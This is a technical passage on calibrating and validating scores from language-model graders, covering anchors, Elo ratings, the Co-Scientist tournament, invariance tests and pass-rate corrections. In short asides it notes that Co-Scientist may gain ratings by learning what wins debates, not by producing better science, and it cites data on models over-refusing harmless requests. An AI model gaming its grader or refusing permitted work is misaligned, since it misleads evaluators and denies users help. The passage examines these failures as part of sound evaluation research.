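An evaluator can do the same with model graders by having each one score a few reference proofs of known quality along with the target proof. The scores below are invented.

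| Proof | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference with a fatal error | 6 | 2 |
| Reference with a repairable gap | 8 | 5 |
| Flawless reference | 9 | 8 |
| Target | 7 | 6 |

The graders disagree about whether the target proof can be repaired, even though their scores for it, 7 and 6, are close. Grader 1 ranks it below the proof with a repairable gap and grader 2 ranks it above that proof, so grader 2 is more favourable despite giving the lower score.

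For model graders, response consistency requires that a grader judge reference proofs by the same standard as target proofs. This can fail if the grader memorized a published reference in training, or if the references are short and the targets run to fifty pages. Vignette equivalence requires that every grader see the same quality in each reference, which is less plausible. A weak grader may give the fatally flawed proof a 6 because it missed the error, not because it is lenient. The correction would treat the 6 as leniency and lower the grader's other scores, including those for proofs without errors.

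Survey respondents also know their own circumstances, so correcting for how they use the scale removes much of the problem. But a grader may be wrong about the target proof, and reference proofs can show only what a 7 from this grader usually means, not whether this particular 7 is deserved.

### Synthetic reference cases

Reference cases of known quality are scarce, so an evaluator may prefer to generate them. *Align Before You Combine* (2026) proposes choosing features that each push the quality of interest in one direction, dividing each feature into ordered levels, and creating a case for every combination of levels. In its main example, the quality is how urgently a house needs energy improvements, and the features are heating efficiency, cooling efficiency, roof insulation and wall insulation. Five levels of each give 5⁴ = 625 imaginary houses.

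Every grader scores all the imaginary houses, and these scores have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each grader. A new house's score then becomes

standardised score = (raw score − μ) / σ

If one grader's scores on the synthetic cases have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and another's have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, then scores of 80 and 6 both become 1. The combined score is the average of these standardized scores across graders. Like a mean-sigma link, this method shifts and stretches each grader's scale but keeps the order of the cases, so it doesn't correct a grader that orders them wrongly.

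The method was tested on three labelled datasets, with four hand-written scoring formulas for each. Accuracy was measured by the rank correlation between the combined score and the true value for house prices and wine quality, and by AUROC for breast cancer.

| Scores combined by | House prices | Wine quality | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging raw scores | 0.859 | 0.192 | 0.957 |
| Standardising on synthetic cases | 0.890 | 0.556 | 0.984 |
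| Standardising on the actual sample | 0.908 | 0.546 | 0.983 |

Putting the formulas on a common scale clearly helped, most of all for wine. But standardising on the actual sample worked about as well as using synthetic cases, and somewhat better for house prices.

A different advantage of synthetic cases for transfer is that they keep the scale the same when the sample changes. If an evaluator standardises scores separately within a batch of good proofs and a batch of bad ones, both batches average 0. With a fixed set of reference cases, the bad batch would get a lower average. The three comparisons don't test this advantage because each uses only one dataset.

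They also don't involve model graders. Only the energy example used a language model as a grader, to score inspection notes that had no labels to compare with. The model gave the worst and second-worst levels of insulation the same score. An evaluator can use ordered cases to find out which differences in quality a grader misses.

To apply the idea to proofs, an evaluator could plant one, two and three errors in copies of a correct proof. The evaluator would have to assume that each added error makes the proof worse, just as *Align Before You Combine* assumes that each step in a feature moves the quality in the same direction. Planted errors may be easier to notice than the ones systems make, so a grader could order the altered proofs perfectly and still do badly on proofs written by systems.

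### Elo ratings

Another way to avoid differences in how graders use a scale is to ask them only which of two answers is better. Elo ratings, which chess players have long used, turn the results into numbers. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of two competitors, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A competitor 200 points ahead should win 76% of the time, and one 400 points ahead should win 91% of the time. This rating model is the item response model with an opponent in place of the question and the same slope for every pair.

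After each comparison, the winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the formula's estimate of the winner's chance of winning and K scales the change. With K = 32, a competitor rated 1,400 who beats one rated 1,200 gains about 8 points. If the lower-rated competitor wins, it gains about 24.

The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which one number per competitor explains all the results. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested that assumption on chess, tennis, five other games, and people's votes between answers from language models. They rejected it on all eight datasets. Elo ratings still often predicted results better than more complex systems, because most competitors had played too few games for a complex system to learn from.

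Ratings can predict well and still produce an incorrect ranking. Tang and colleagues warn that some ways of choosing opponents can cause the ratings to put competitors in the wrong order, even when a consistent order exists.

### Why a rating has no absolute zero

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so a rating of 1,500 can be interpreted only relative to other ratings in the same pool. Comparing ratings from different pools requires a shared competitor. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) takes a system that appears in all its collections of votes and fixes that system's rating at a constant, such as 1,000, to make ratings comparable between collections.

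A single shared competitor can align the zero points of two rating scales but not their units. Suppose a grader decides 20% of its comparisons by coin toss. A competitor who should beat another 91% of the time will win only 83%, and the 400-point gap between them will shrink to about 270. Correcting for this shrinkage takes at least two shared competitors, just as a mean-sigma link needs at least two questions to estimate a scale factor.

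Lushtaku and colleagues also tested replacing the human voters with a model grader. The grader judged 2,000 comparisons among 20 language models, and the ratings calculated from its judgments differed from the ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. When two systems are that far apart, the higher-rated one wins about 58% of the time.

On single comparisons, the same underlying model agreed with people only slightly more often than chance (kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Errors are more likely to cancel out in the rating of a system that takes part in hundreds of comparisons than in the rating of a single answer that takes part in only a few.

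### Anchoring ratings to items of known quality

An evaluator can give ratings a meaning outside their own pool by including items whose quality is known. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with 150 Chinese paintings. For each of three kinds of painting, five experts scored 50 works from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. The experts agreed more closely on the comparisons than on the scores, but the comparisons alone gave ratings in arbitrary units.

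Zhao and colleagues therefore picked anchor paintings from those on which the experts' scores agreed. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved every anchor's Elo rating partway towards the value matching its average score. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the anchors to convert any rating into a score between 1 and 5.

Zhao and colleagues checked the result by calculating ratings with a second statistical method. The two methods gave almost the same scores with anchors but differed more without them, and the mean absolute error on the five-point scale rose from 0.157 to 0.282. The anchors tie the scale to what these experts agreed on, which they distinguish from a universal standard of beauty.

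For a larger collection, they had a vision-language model compare a pool of 50 paintings with one another and then froze the ratings. The model compared each further painting with ten random members of the pool, which was enough to estimate its rating. An evaluator could place target answers on a scale in the same way. But the pool's ratings came from the model's own judgments, so freezing them keeps the scale stable but doesn't make it correct. To interpret an answer's position on the scale, the evaluator would need a pool of answers that experts have already graded.

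### The tournament in Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist is the most prominent system that carries Elo ratings from questions with known answers to questions without them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a group of cooperating programs built on the Gemini 2.0 language models. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026), but the models it tested date from around the beginning of 2025.

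A scientist describes a research goal, and the system proposes hypotheses, reviews them and enters them in a tournament. Every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. A model grader compares hypotheses in pairs, and for the highly rated ones it simulates a debate between scientists before deciding. The system then writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones and enters those too. It also adds a summary of which arguments tend to win and lose to the instructions for later rounds.

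Each research goal has its own tournament. With standard Elo updates, the winner gains what the loser loses, so the average rating stays near 1,200 whether the hypotheses are good or bad. The system also prioritizes comparisons between similar hypotheses and comparisons involving new and highly rated ones, so Tang and colleagues' warning about the choice of opponents applies.

### The check on GPQA

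Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on GPQA diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal and checked every answer in the tournament against the answer key. Then they grouped the answers from all the questions by rating, in 50-point ranges, and calculated the share correct in each range.

Answers with high ratings could come mainly from easy questions, so Gottweis and colleagues measured how easy each question was by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times and taking the share of correct answers. They report that higher ratings went with higher accuracy. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of questions.

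The 78.4% depends on both how good the answers were and how well the tournament chose among them. If 75% of all the answers had been correct, choosing at random would have reached 75%. The comparison between rating groups is therefore better evidence about the ratings than this figure.

### Ratings on open research goals

Gottweis and colleagues then used the ratings on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, that had no known answers. They divided the hypotheses for each goal into ten equal groups, in the order the system produced them. Later groups had higher ratings, both for their best hypothesis and for the average of their top ten.

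This shows that the grader preferred the later hypotheses to the earlier ones. The later hypotheses may have been better science, or the system may have learned what wins debates, since it builds on past winners and on summaries of past debates. Gottweis and colleagues say the system does not directly optimise the rating, but they also describe the rating as a key metric that guides the system's improvement. A hypothesis could therefore gain rating points without being better science, much as the clickbait advertisement in Athey and colleagues' example gains clicks.

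Seven biomedical experts set 15 of the goals and wrote down their best guesses at a solution. These guesses entered the tournament along with answers from five other language models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually got higher ratings than all of them. The system's revisions of the experts' guesses ended up with even higher ratings.

Here all the competitors on a goal were rated in the same pool, so they can be compared even though the scale has no fixed zero. But the grader may be biased, because it is part of Co-Scientist and runs on the same model that wrote Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Lushtaku and colleagues note that model graders tend to favour their own output. To address this, Gottweis and colleagues had four other models rank the outputs. All four ranked Co-Scientist's highest, though two of them were, like Co-Scientist's own model, versions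 of Gemini 2.0.

Experts then ranked the outputs of four systems from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 of the 15 goals they had set, without knowing which system had written which output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank (2.36) and the highest marks for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5).

Random ranking would give an average rank of 2.5, and with 11 goals this average would typically vary by about 0.34. Co-Scientist's lead over chance is less than half of that, so the rankings are consistent with the experts having no preference. Gottweis and colleagues say that the experts' preferences agree with the ratings, but also that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions. The second statement is better supported, because eleven rankings are too few to confirm the clear lead that Co-Scientist had in its own tournament.

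### Laboratory tests

Researchers tested some of the hypotheses in the laboratory. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists reviewed 30 top-ranked suggestions for reusing existing drugs, and researchers tested five drugs. Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations and drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three of the drugs without earlier evidence. For liver fibrosis, experts selected three of its suggested targets, and researchers tested drugs against them on small liver models grown from human cells.

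| Hypotheses | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs from the top 30 | 5 | 3 inhibited the cancer cells |
| Leukaemia drugs without earlier evidence | 3 | 1 inhibited the cancer cells |
| Combinations of leukaemia drugs | 7 | 6 reinforced each other in at least one of two cell lines, 2 in both |
| Targets for liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 led to drugs that reduced fibrosis |

KIRA6, the one successful drug without earlier evidence, was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against the non-cancerous control cells. But two of the other leukaemia lines needed a higher dose than the control cells did. Gottweis and colleagues stress that such tests are an early check and don't replace clinical research.

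In another case, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. They already had an answer but had not published it. The system's top-ranked hypothesis, that the elements use the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts, matched their finding.

These results show that the system can produce hypotheses that survive a first experiment. They are much weaker evidence that the ratings predict success, because the researchers tested only hypotheses near the top, usually after experts had chosen among them. Four of the eight single leukaemia drugs worked, but nobody knows how many from the bottom of the list would have worked. To find out, researchers would have to test low-rated hypotheses too. If half of the high-rated hypotheses work and a fifth of the low-rated ones do, they would need to test about 40 of each for an 80% chance of detecting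 the difference.

### What the GPQA result supports

For multiple-choice science questions, the GPQA check supports the weakest of the four claims about scores, that they can rank answers. If the ratings had been unrelated to accuracy on those questions, nobody would have had reason to trust them on open goals. The test is useful, but the two kinds of task differ in several ways.

The better answer on GPQA is the correct one, but the grader of a research goal also considers novelty and testability, so a true but familiar hypothesis may rightly lose. This is a conditional shift, so reweighting the GPQA questions wouldn't correct for it. GPQA also always includes a correct answer among its four options, while every hypothesis in a tournament may be false.

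The base rate of correct answers is probably lower on research goals too. Suppose 65% of Co-Scientist's answers on GPQA were correct, and choosing the top-rated ones raised that to 78.4%. If a top rating were equally strong evidence on a research goal where 5% of the hypotheses are true, the top-rated hypothesis would be true about 9% of the time. The ranking would still be useful, but anyone who read the top rating as a 78% chance of being right would be badly misled.

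Another experiment by Gottweis and colleagues suggests that the system's own reviews are weaker evidence of correctness for research hypotheses than for GPQA questions. They built a second test from 200 biology preprints that appeared after the model's training data ended, in which the system had to rediscover a paper's hypothesis without access to the paper. When the reviews drew on lessons from earlier reviews, they predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.634 on GPQA and 0.597 on the preprint test. Without those lessons, the figures were 0.629 and 0.521, the latter close to chance. These figures describe the reviews and not the Elo ratings, but the preprint test is much closer to the intended use than GPQA's multiple-choice questions are.

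The preprints also allowed a check on novelty scores, because the published ideas were known not to be new. The reviewing program gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one, which shows that searching the literature helps it recognise old ideas. Every idea in the check was old, so the result doesn't show whether the program gives new ideas higher scores.

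Researchers could anchor a tournament on an open goal by entering both hypotheses that unpublished experiments have confirmed and hypotheses that they have refuted. The microbiologists could have entered their own explanation along with any they had ruled out. If a refuted explanation had ranked near the top, they would have learned that a high rating on that goal was poor evidence of truth, even without knowing whether any of Co-Scientist's hypotheses were true.

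## Test whether the scale keeps its meaning

Two scales can link well even if the grader applies a different standard to the target tasks. To look for such changes, psychometricians compare how the same questions work in different groups of people, and laboratory scientists compare how reference samples and patients' samples behave on different instruments. Most of these tests need no answer key, so an evaluator can run them on target tasks.

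### Same structure, same loadings, same intercepts

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same true ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the condition as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of the scores X, ξ is the true quality and g is the group. They call it necessary for comparing scores between populations. For a transferred scale, the groups are the anchor tasks and the target tasks, and an answer of a given quality must be equally likely to get each score in both.

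A scale is invariant if answers of equal quality get the same distribution of scores on both tasks. If quality just means correct or incorrect, this is the label-shift assumption. Even when it holds exactly, the same score can stand for a different probability of being correct if the share of correct answers changes between tasks.

Researchers usually test invariance in steps, using a model of each observed score:

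X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here i is an item, such as an exam question or a marking criterion like rigour. The loading λ_i is how much the score rises when quality rises by one unit, the intercept α_i is the score when quality is zero, and ε_i is noise. Because nobody observes quality, ξ, the evaluator needs several scores for each answer, from different criteria or graders.

| What is the same in both sets | Comparison it permits |
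|---|---|
| Structure: the same items reflect the same underlying qualities | None between scores, but the scores describe the same kind of quality |
| Loadings as well | Differences between answers, such as whether a revision helped more in one set than in the other |
| Intercepts as well | Average quality in the two sets |

Suppose a grader's mark for rigour is 2 + 1.5ξ on anchor tasks and 3 + 1.5ξ on target tasks, where ξ is the answer's quality. A one-unit improvement in quality adds 1.5 points in both sets, so the evaluator can compare improvements. But an answer of quality 2 gets 5 on the anchors and 6 on the targets, so the target answers look better on average than they are. If the loading on the targets were 0.75 instead of 1.5, improvements would not be comparable either.

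To test the loadings, researchers fit the model to both sets twice, once letting the loadings differ between the sets and once forcing them to be equal. If the second version fits significantly worse, they reject equal loadings. They then test the intercepts the same way.

Personality tests show how the structure can fail. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three language models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and that their answers lacked the five-trait structure found in people. The usual measure of internal consistency still looked acceptable. Average scores can also look normal. Sühr and colleagues point out that these tests score some statements in reverse, so a model that always picks the same option can get a middling score on every trait, much like an average person.

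A single overall score can also combine qualities that conflict. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 134 language models on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that penalises refusing harmless ones. The meaning of an average over such benchmarks would therefore depend on how much weight each one had.

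### Differential item functioning

A grader can also cause differential item functioning, where an item is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. In the invented example below, a model grader passes or fails literature reviews written by wordy and concise systems. The evaluator first sorts the systems into two ability levels by their results on tasks with answer keys.

| Ability on tasks with keys | Concise systems: reviews passed | Wordy systems: reviews passed |
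|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 50 (20%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| High | 90 of 150 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Both levels | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The two groups pass equally often overall, but at each level of ability the wordy systems' pass rate is 20 percentage points higher. The overall rates don't show this difference because most of the wordy group's reviews come from low-ability systems.

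Testers often summarise such a table with the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio. At each ability level, let a and b be the numbers of passes and fails for wordy systems, c and d the same numbers for concise systems, and n the total. Then

odds ratio = Σ(ad / n) / Σ(bc / n) = (12 + 12) / (4.5 + 4.5) = 2.7

The odds of passing are 2.7 times as high for a wordy system as for a less wordy system of equal ability. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times. With a fifth as many answers and the same pass rates, the difference would not be statistically significant, so a small sample can easily miss differential functioning.

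The odds ratio doesn't show whether the grader is lenient towards long reviews or wordy systems really write better ones. The sorting into ability levels also has to be fair. If the same lenient grader had marked the tasks used to measure ability, wordy systems would have been placed too high, which would hide some of the leniency.

Adding a second grader can show whether the leniency is specific to one class of tasks. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 answers in each of three classes.

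| Class of tasks | Passed by grader 1 | Passed by grader 2 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra proofs | 40 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Geometry proofs | 42 | 31 | 1.6 |
| Literature reviews | 70 | 30 | 5.4 |

Grader 1 is slightly more lenient than grader 2 on proofs and much more lenient on literature reviews, so a correction fitted on the proofs would leave most of the difference on the reviews uncorrected. The evaluator can't tell whether grader 1 became more lenient on the reviews or grader 2 became stricter.

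*Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates this kind of effect for model graders labelling hate speech. Its statistical model has a term for each pair of grader and item, which is zero if the grader is as severe on that item as its general severity predicts. The term was negative for every grader on the overall question of whether a text is hate speech, so they were all less severe on that question than predicted. The largest disagreements with people suggested that the graders read the rubric's severe items more literally than people did but applied the overall label more broadly.

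Graders may also agree on the average quality of answers but find different answers hard to grade. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found this when comparing human and model graders, and suggests sending human reviewers the cases that are easy for people but hard for models.

### Commutability

Medical laboratories have a similar problem when they use reference samples to align two measuring procedures. Manufacturers may freeze-dry a reference sample or add the substance of interest to it, which can affect one procedure's reading and not the other's. A reference sample is commutable if the relationship between the two procedures' results is the same for it as for patients' samples.

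Suppose procedure B reads about 10% higher than procedure A on patients' samples. When A reads 50, B usually reads between 52 and 58. A freeze-dried reference sample, however, reads 50 on both. A laboratory that relied on the reference sample would conclude that the procedures agree, and patients would keep getting results about 10% higher from B.

To test a reference sample, the laboratory measures it and a few dozen patients' samples with both procedures. It fits a line to the patients' results and draws a band around the line that should contain 95% of further patients' samples. If the reference sample falls outside the band, it isn't commutable. Noisy measurements widen the band, which makes the test easier to pass. The laboratory can avoid this by deciding beforehand how far from the line a reference sample may lie, based on how large an error would matter to patients.

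An evaluator can test anchor tasks in the same way, with two graders in place of the measuring procedures and target answers in place of the patients' samples. Suppose grader 2 scores forty target proofs about one point lower than grader 1 does, with 95% of its scores within 1.2 points of that pattern. Grader 1 gives a reference proof 6, so grader 2's score should fall between 3.8 and 6.2, but grader 2 gives it 8. If the evaluator aligned the graders on this reference proof by subtracting two points from all of grader 2's scores, their scores on the target proofs would differ by about three points instead of one.

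This test checks part of the response consistency that the vignette method assumes, and it needs no answer key for the target proofs. The result applies only to the two graders tested, so adding a third means repeating the test on the reference proofs. Two graders can also pass if they miss the same faults in the target proofs, because the relationship between their scores doesn't change.

### Severity and halo in essay grading

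Current model graders differ very widely in their intercepts. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, each three times. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English school essays, each already scored by two trained people. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

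The study measured severity, which is how far a grader's scores fall below the human scores on average. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human average and the most severe scored 189 points below it. All twelve models still had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant difference does not affect correlation. On the English essays, the models' severity spanned 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two trained people differed by about 1%. A wider span is expected from eleven models than from two people, but the standard deviation of severity was also 8 to 15 times as large for the models.

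The models' severity did not carry over reliably between the Brazilian and English essays. After putting both on a common scale, Sunkavalli found that five of the eleven models differed in severity between them. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the Brazilian essays 52 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on average, about 5% of the scale. On the English essays, it gave lower marks than Sonnet 4.6 in all four sets, by an average of 13% of the scale. An evaluator could have discovered this reversal without human scores by comparing the two models' marks, as in a commutability test. Language, rubric and type of essay all differed, so the cause is unclear. But changing only the rubric, from five separate marks to one overall mark, shifted some models' severity by nearly as much.

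Loadings may differ too. Models scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include many that the human graders overrated. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one trained grader's scores and compared the models' scores with the other grader's. The models still compressed the scale in two of the four sets of essays, but they did not compress it in the third and stretched it in the fourth.

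Correcting a grader's average severity helps only partly. A correction estimated from 100 human-scored Brazilian essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. At a pass mark of 600, one severe model had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. The correction reduced this to 10% but caused another 16% to pass wrongly.

A new version of a model can grade more harshly or leniently than the old one. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. An evaluator can detect such changes by having both versions grade the same essays. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes in the study. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

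Halo is the tendency of a grader's general impression of an essay to influence the separate marks they give it for grammar, argument and so on. It can make a test of structure misleading, because marks that all follow one impression look like consistent measurements of one quality. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation remaining between a grader's marks after allowing for the essay's overall quality.

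In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, the models marked Brazilian essays and trained people marked English ones. The average was 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for the people. When Sunkavalli then had the models mark the same English essays on the same traits as the people, the result reversed.

| English essays | Models (median) | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

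When the calculation left out the models, the people's halo values had been between 0 and 0.26, so halo figures from different analyses are not comparable. Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the first result and treats the question as open. Asking for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the median halo of the six cheaper models, from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Sensitivity to real changes

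A grader that gives every answer a 7 has equal loadings and equal intercepts on any two sets of tasks, because all its loadings are zero. So an evaluator also has to check that scores change when quality does. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested both properties on sentences from scientific writing, asking graders to judge whether a claim went further than its evidence.

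Chen and colleagues used one family of models to edit the sentences and another to check the edits. Some edits made the claim stronger or broader, for example by changing "some" to "all" or deleting "may". Others changed only the form, such as the order of the clauses. Three people then judged whether either version claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which was the original. Chen and colleagues removed pairs whose edits had not worked as intended, as well as the kinds of edit on which the three people disagreed too often. This left 342 of the 478 edited pairs.

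Chen and colleagues had seven models from other families grade the sentences numerically, and set each model's cut-off between verdicts so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the neutral edits. The models kept their verdicts on 94.5% of neutral edits on average, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts changed |
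|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | yes | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to another field | yes | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | yes | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | yes | 35.8% |
| Wider population | yes | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | yes | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | no | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | no | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | no | 2.9% |

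All seven models changed their verdicts more often when a claim covered more cases (38% on average) than when it became more confident (26%), though for one model the gap was only 0.3 percentage points. The pattern didn't hold for every type of change. Removing a condition counts as making a claim more confident, yet the models changed their verdicts more often in response to that than to a wider population.

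The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of the edits that should have mattered. But when it graded the same sentence twice, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Another model had only two usable cut-offs, so it may have detected changes that its grades were too coarse to show. The 94.5% is probably too favourable, because the people often disagreed about whether padding or elaborating a sentence left its claim unchanged, and Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of edit. No remaining neutral edits were designed to add length, a well-known source of bias in model graders.

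The paper describes its results as covering four domains, but it names only one, scientific claims, and gives no figures by domain. Its abstract also presents a finding about how models respond to instructions to be accurate, but the main text lists this as not measured. The low sensitivity is therefore best read as a result about overstated scientific claims. Such claims matter for grading research reports, where leaving out a "may" can make a conclusion unsound.

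Chen and colleagues also examined the labels used to validate graders by training simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On four public collections of paired answers, these predictors picked the preferred answer 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A grader that agrees with such labels on 65% of pairs may therefore be measuring little about quality. Running a surface-only predictor on the anchor tasks would show how much agreement a grader could reach from surface features alone.

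### Small changes to the prompt

Rewording a grading prompt without changing its meaning should not change the scale. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven model graders on prompts altered with typos, extra line breaks and a few synonyms. They fitted an item response model in which each answer has one latent quality θ and each version of the prompt has its own slope and thresholds between ratings.

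They used two measures, neither of which needs the true quality. Prompt consistency looks at how widely θ varies among answers that received the same rating, and at how much this spread changes between versions of the prompt. Its standard deviation across versions, divided by its mean, should be at most 0.10. Marginal reliability is

ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + E[σ²])

where θ̂ is the estimated quality of an answer and σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. It should be at least 0.70, so that most of the variation reflects differences between answers and not estimation error.

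No grader met both standards on every criterion. For summaries, which the graders rated on four criteria, 9 of the 28 grader-criterion pairs met both. For generated and edited images, none of the 42 pairs did. More detailed instructions generally made ratings of conversations more stable across prompts, but barely improved their reliability.

If a rewording lowered every rating by one point without merging any at the bottom of the scale, the consistency measure would not change, because the same answers would still share a rating. The evaluator therefore also has to compare average ratings between prompts. Sunkavalli did this with reworded essay rubrics and found that the order of the models by severity stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

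### Errors that every item or grader shares

The tests for equal loadings and intercepts find items that behave differently from the rest. Suppose a grader becomes more lenient on target tasks in a way that raises every intercept by λ_i c, where c is a constant. Its scores are then

α_i + λ_i c + λ_i ξ + ε_i = α_i + λ_i (ξ + c) + ε_i

An unchanged grader would give these scores if every target answer were better by c. The two cases produce the same data, like the two worlds in Afrin and Shihab's proof, so no analysis of the scores can tell them apart. With all loadings equal to 1 and c = 1, the evaluator would overestimate the quality of the target answers by one unit.

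If the grader becomes lenient on only one of five criteria, the test can detect that this criterion has moved relative to the other four. But if it becomes lenient on four, the one unchanged criterion looks too severe, and an evaluator who drops that criterion removes the only correct score. The same formula applies when i stands for different graders marking the same answers, and the same problem can arise there because model graders often share errors.

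Graders can do well on internal tests and still disagree with people. The graders that Choi and colleagues tested on images had marginal reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, higher than for most text tasks, but their ratings had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the same images. High reliability therefore doesn't establish that the graders measured what people meant by image quality, though the human ratings are not ground truth either.

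An evaluator can plant errors in target answers to create versions that are known to be worse than the originals. A grader that gives both versions the same score has failed, whatever the quality of the original. This tests the loadings but leaves c unknown, because the evaluator still doesn't know how good the original was. To find c, the evaluator needs target answers of known quality. If scores typically vary by 1.5 points around their expected value, about 20 such answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a grader that is one point too lenient.

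## Add a few expert labels, or use agreement when there are none

Experts can mark a random sample of the target answers to provide answers of known quality. The methods that use this sample treat the experts' marks as the truth, which is a mistake if the experts cannot judge the answers. Without experts, the evaluator can only compare graders with one another.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If 40% of the answers are correct, it accepts 0.9 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 54% of them. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, works back from the 54% to the 40%, using the same calculation as Lipton and colleagues' estimate of the base rate:

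π = (p − f) / (a − f)

p is the share of all answers that the grader accepts. As before, a and f are the shares of correct and incorrect answers it accepts, and π is the base rate. In the example, π = (0.54 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.4.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to model graders. With these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct and too low when more are. It also makes improvements look smaller, so a system that improved from 40% to 60% correct would seem to improve only from 54% to 66%.

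The evaluator has to estimate a and f from labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. The standard error of the corrected share is

√[p(1 − p)/n + π² a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀] / (a − f)

where n is the number of graded answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled correct and incorrect answers. The denominator, a − f, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. A small J therefore magnifies every error in the estimates.

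Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. For each of six models, they used the votes on 10% of its comparisons to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates as a grader. They then corrected the grader's verdicts on the other 90%. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true share of wins in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

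If experts have marked a random sample of target answers, an evaluator could also ignore the grader and report the share the experts found correct. Lee and colleagues show that the correction is more precise than this only if the grader is accurate enough, even when it marks an unlimited number of answers. A grader that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers has to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

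The correction has a different advantage for transfer because its labels can come from the anchor tasks, as long as the grader's error rates are the same on the target tasks.

### When the error rates have changed

Suppose mistakes are harder to spot on the target tasks, so the grader accepts 45% of incorrect answers there instead of 30%. If 10% of the target answers are correct, the grader accepts 0.9 × 10% + 0.45 × 90% = 49.5% of all answers. Correcting that pass rate with the anchor error rates gives (0.495 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 32.5%, more than three times the true share. The extra false acceptances raised the pass rate by 13.5 points, and dividing by J = 0.6 turned that into an error of 22.5 points.

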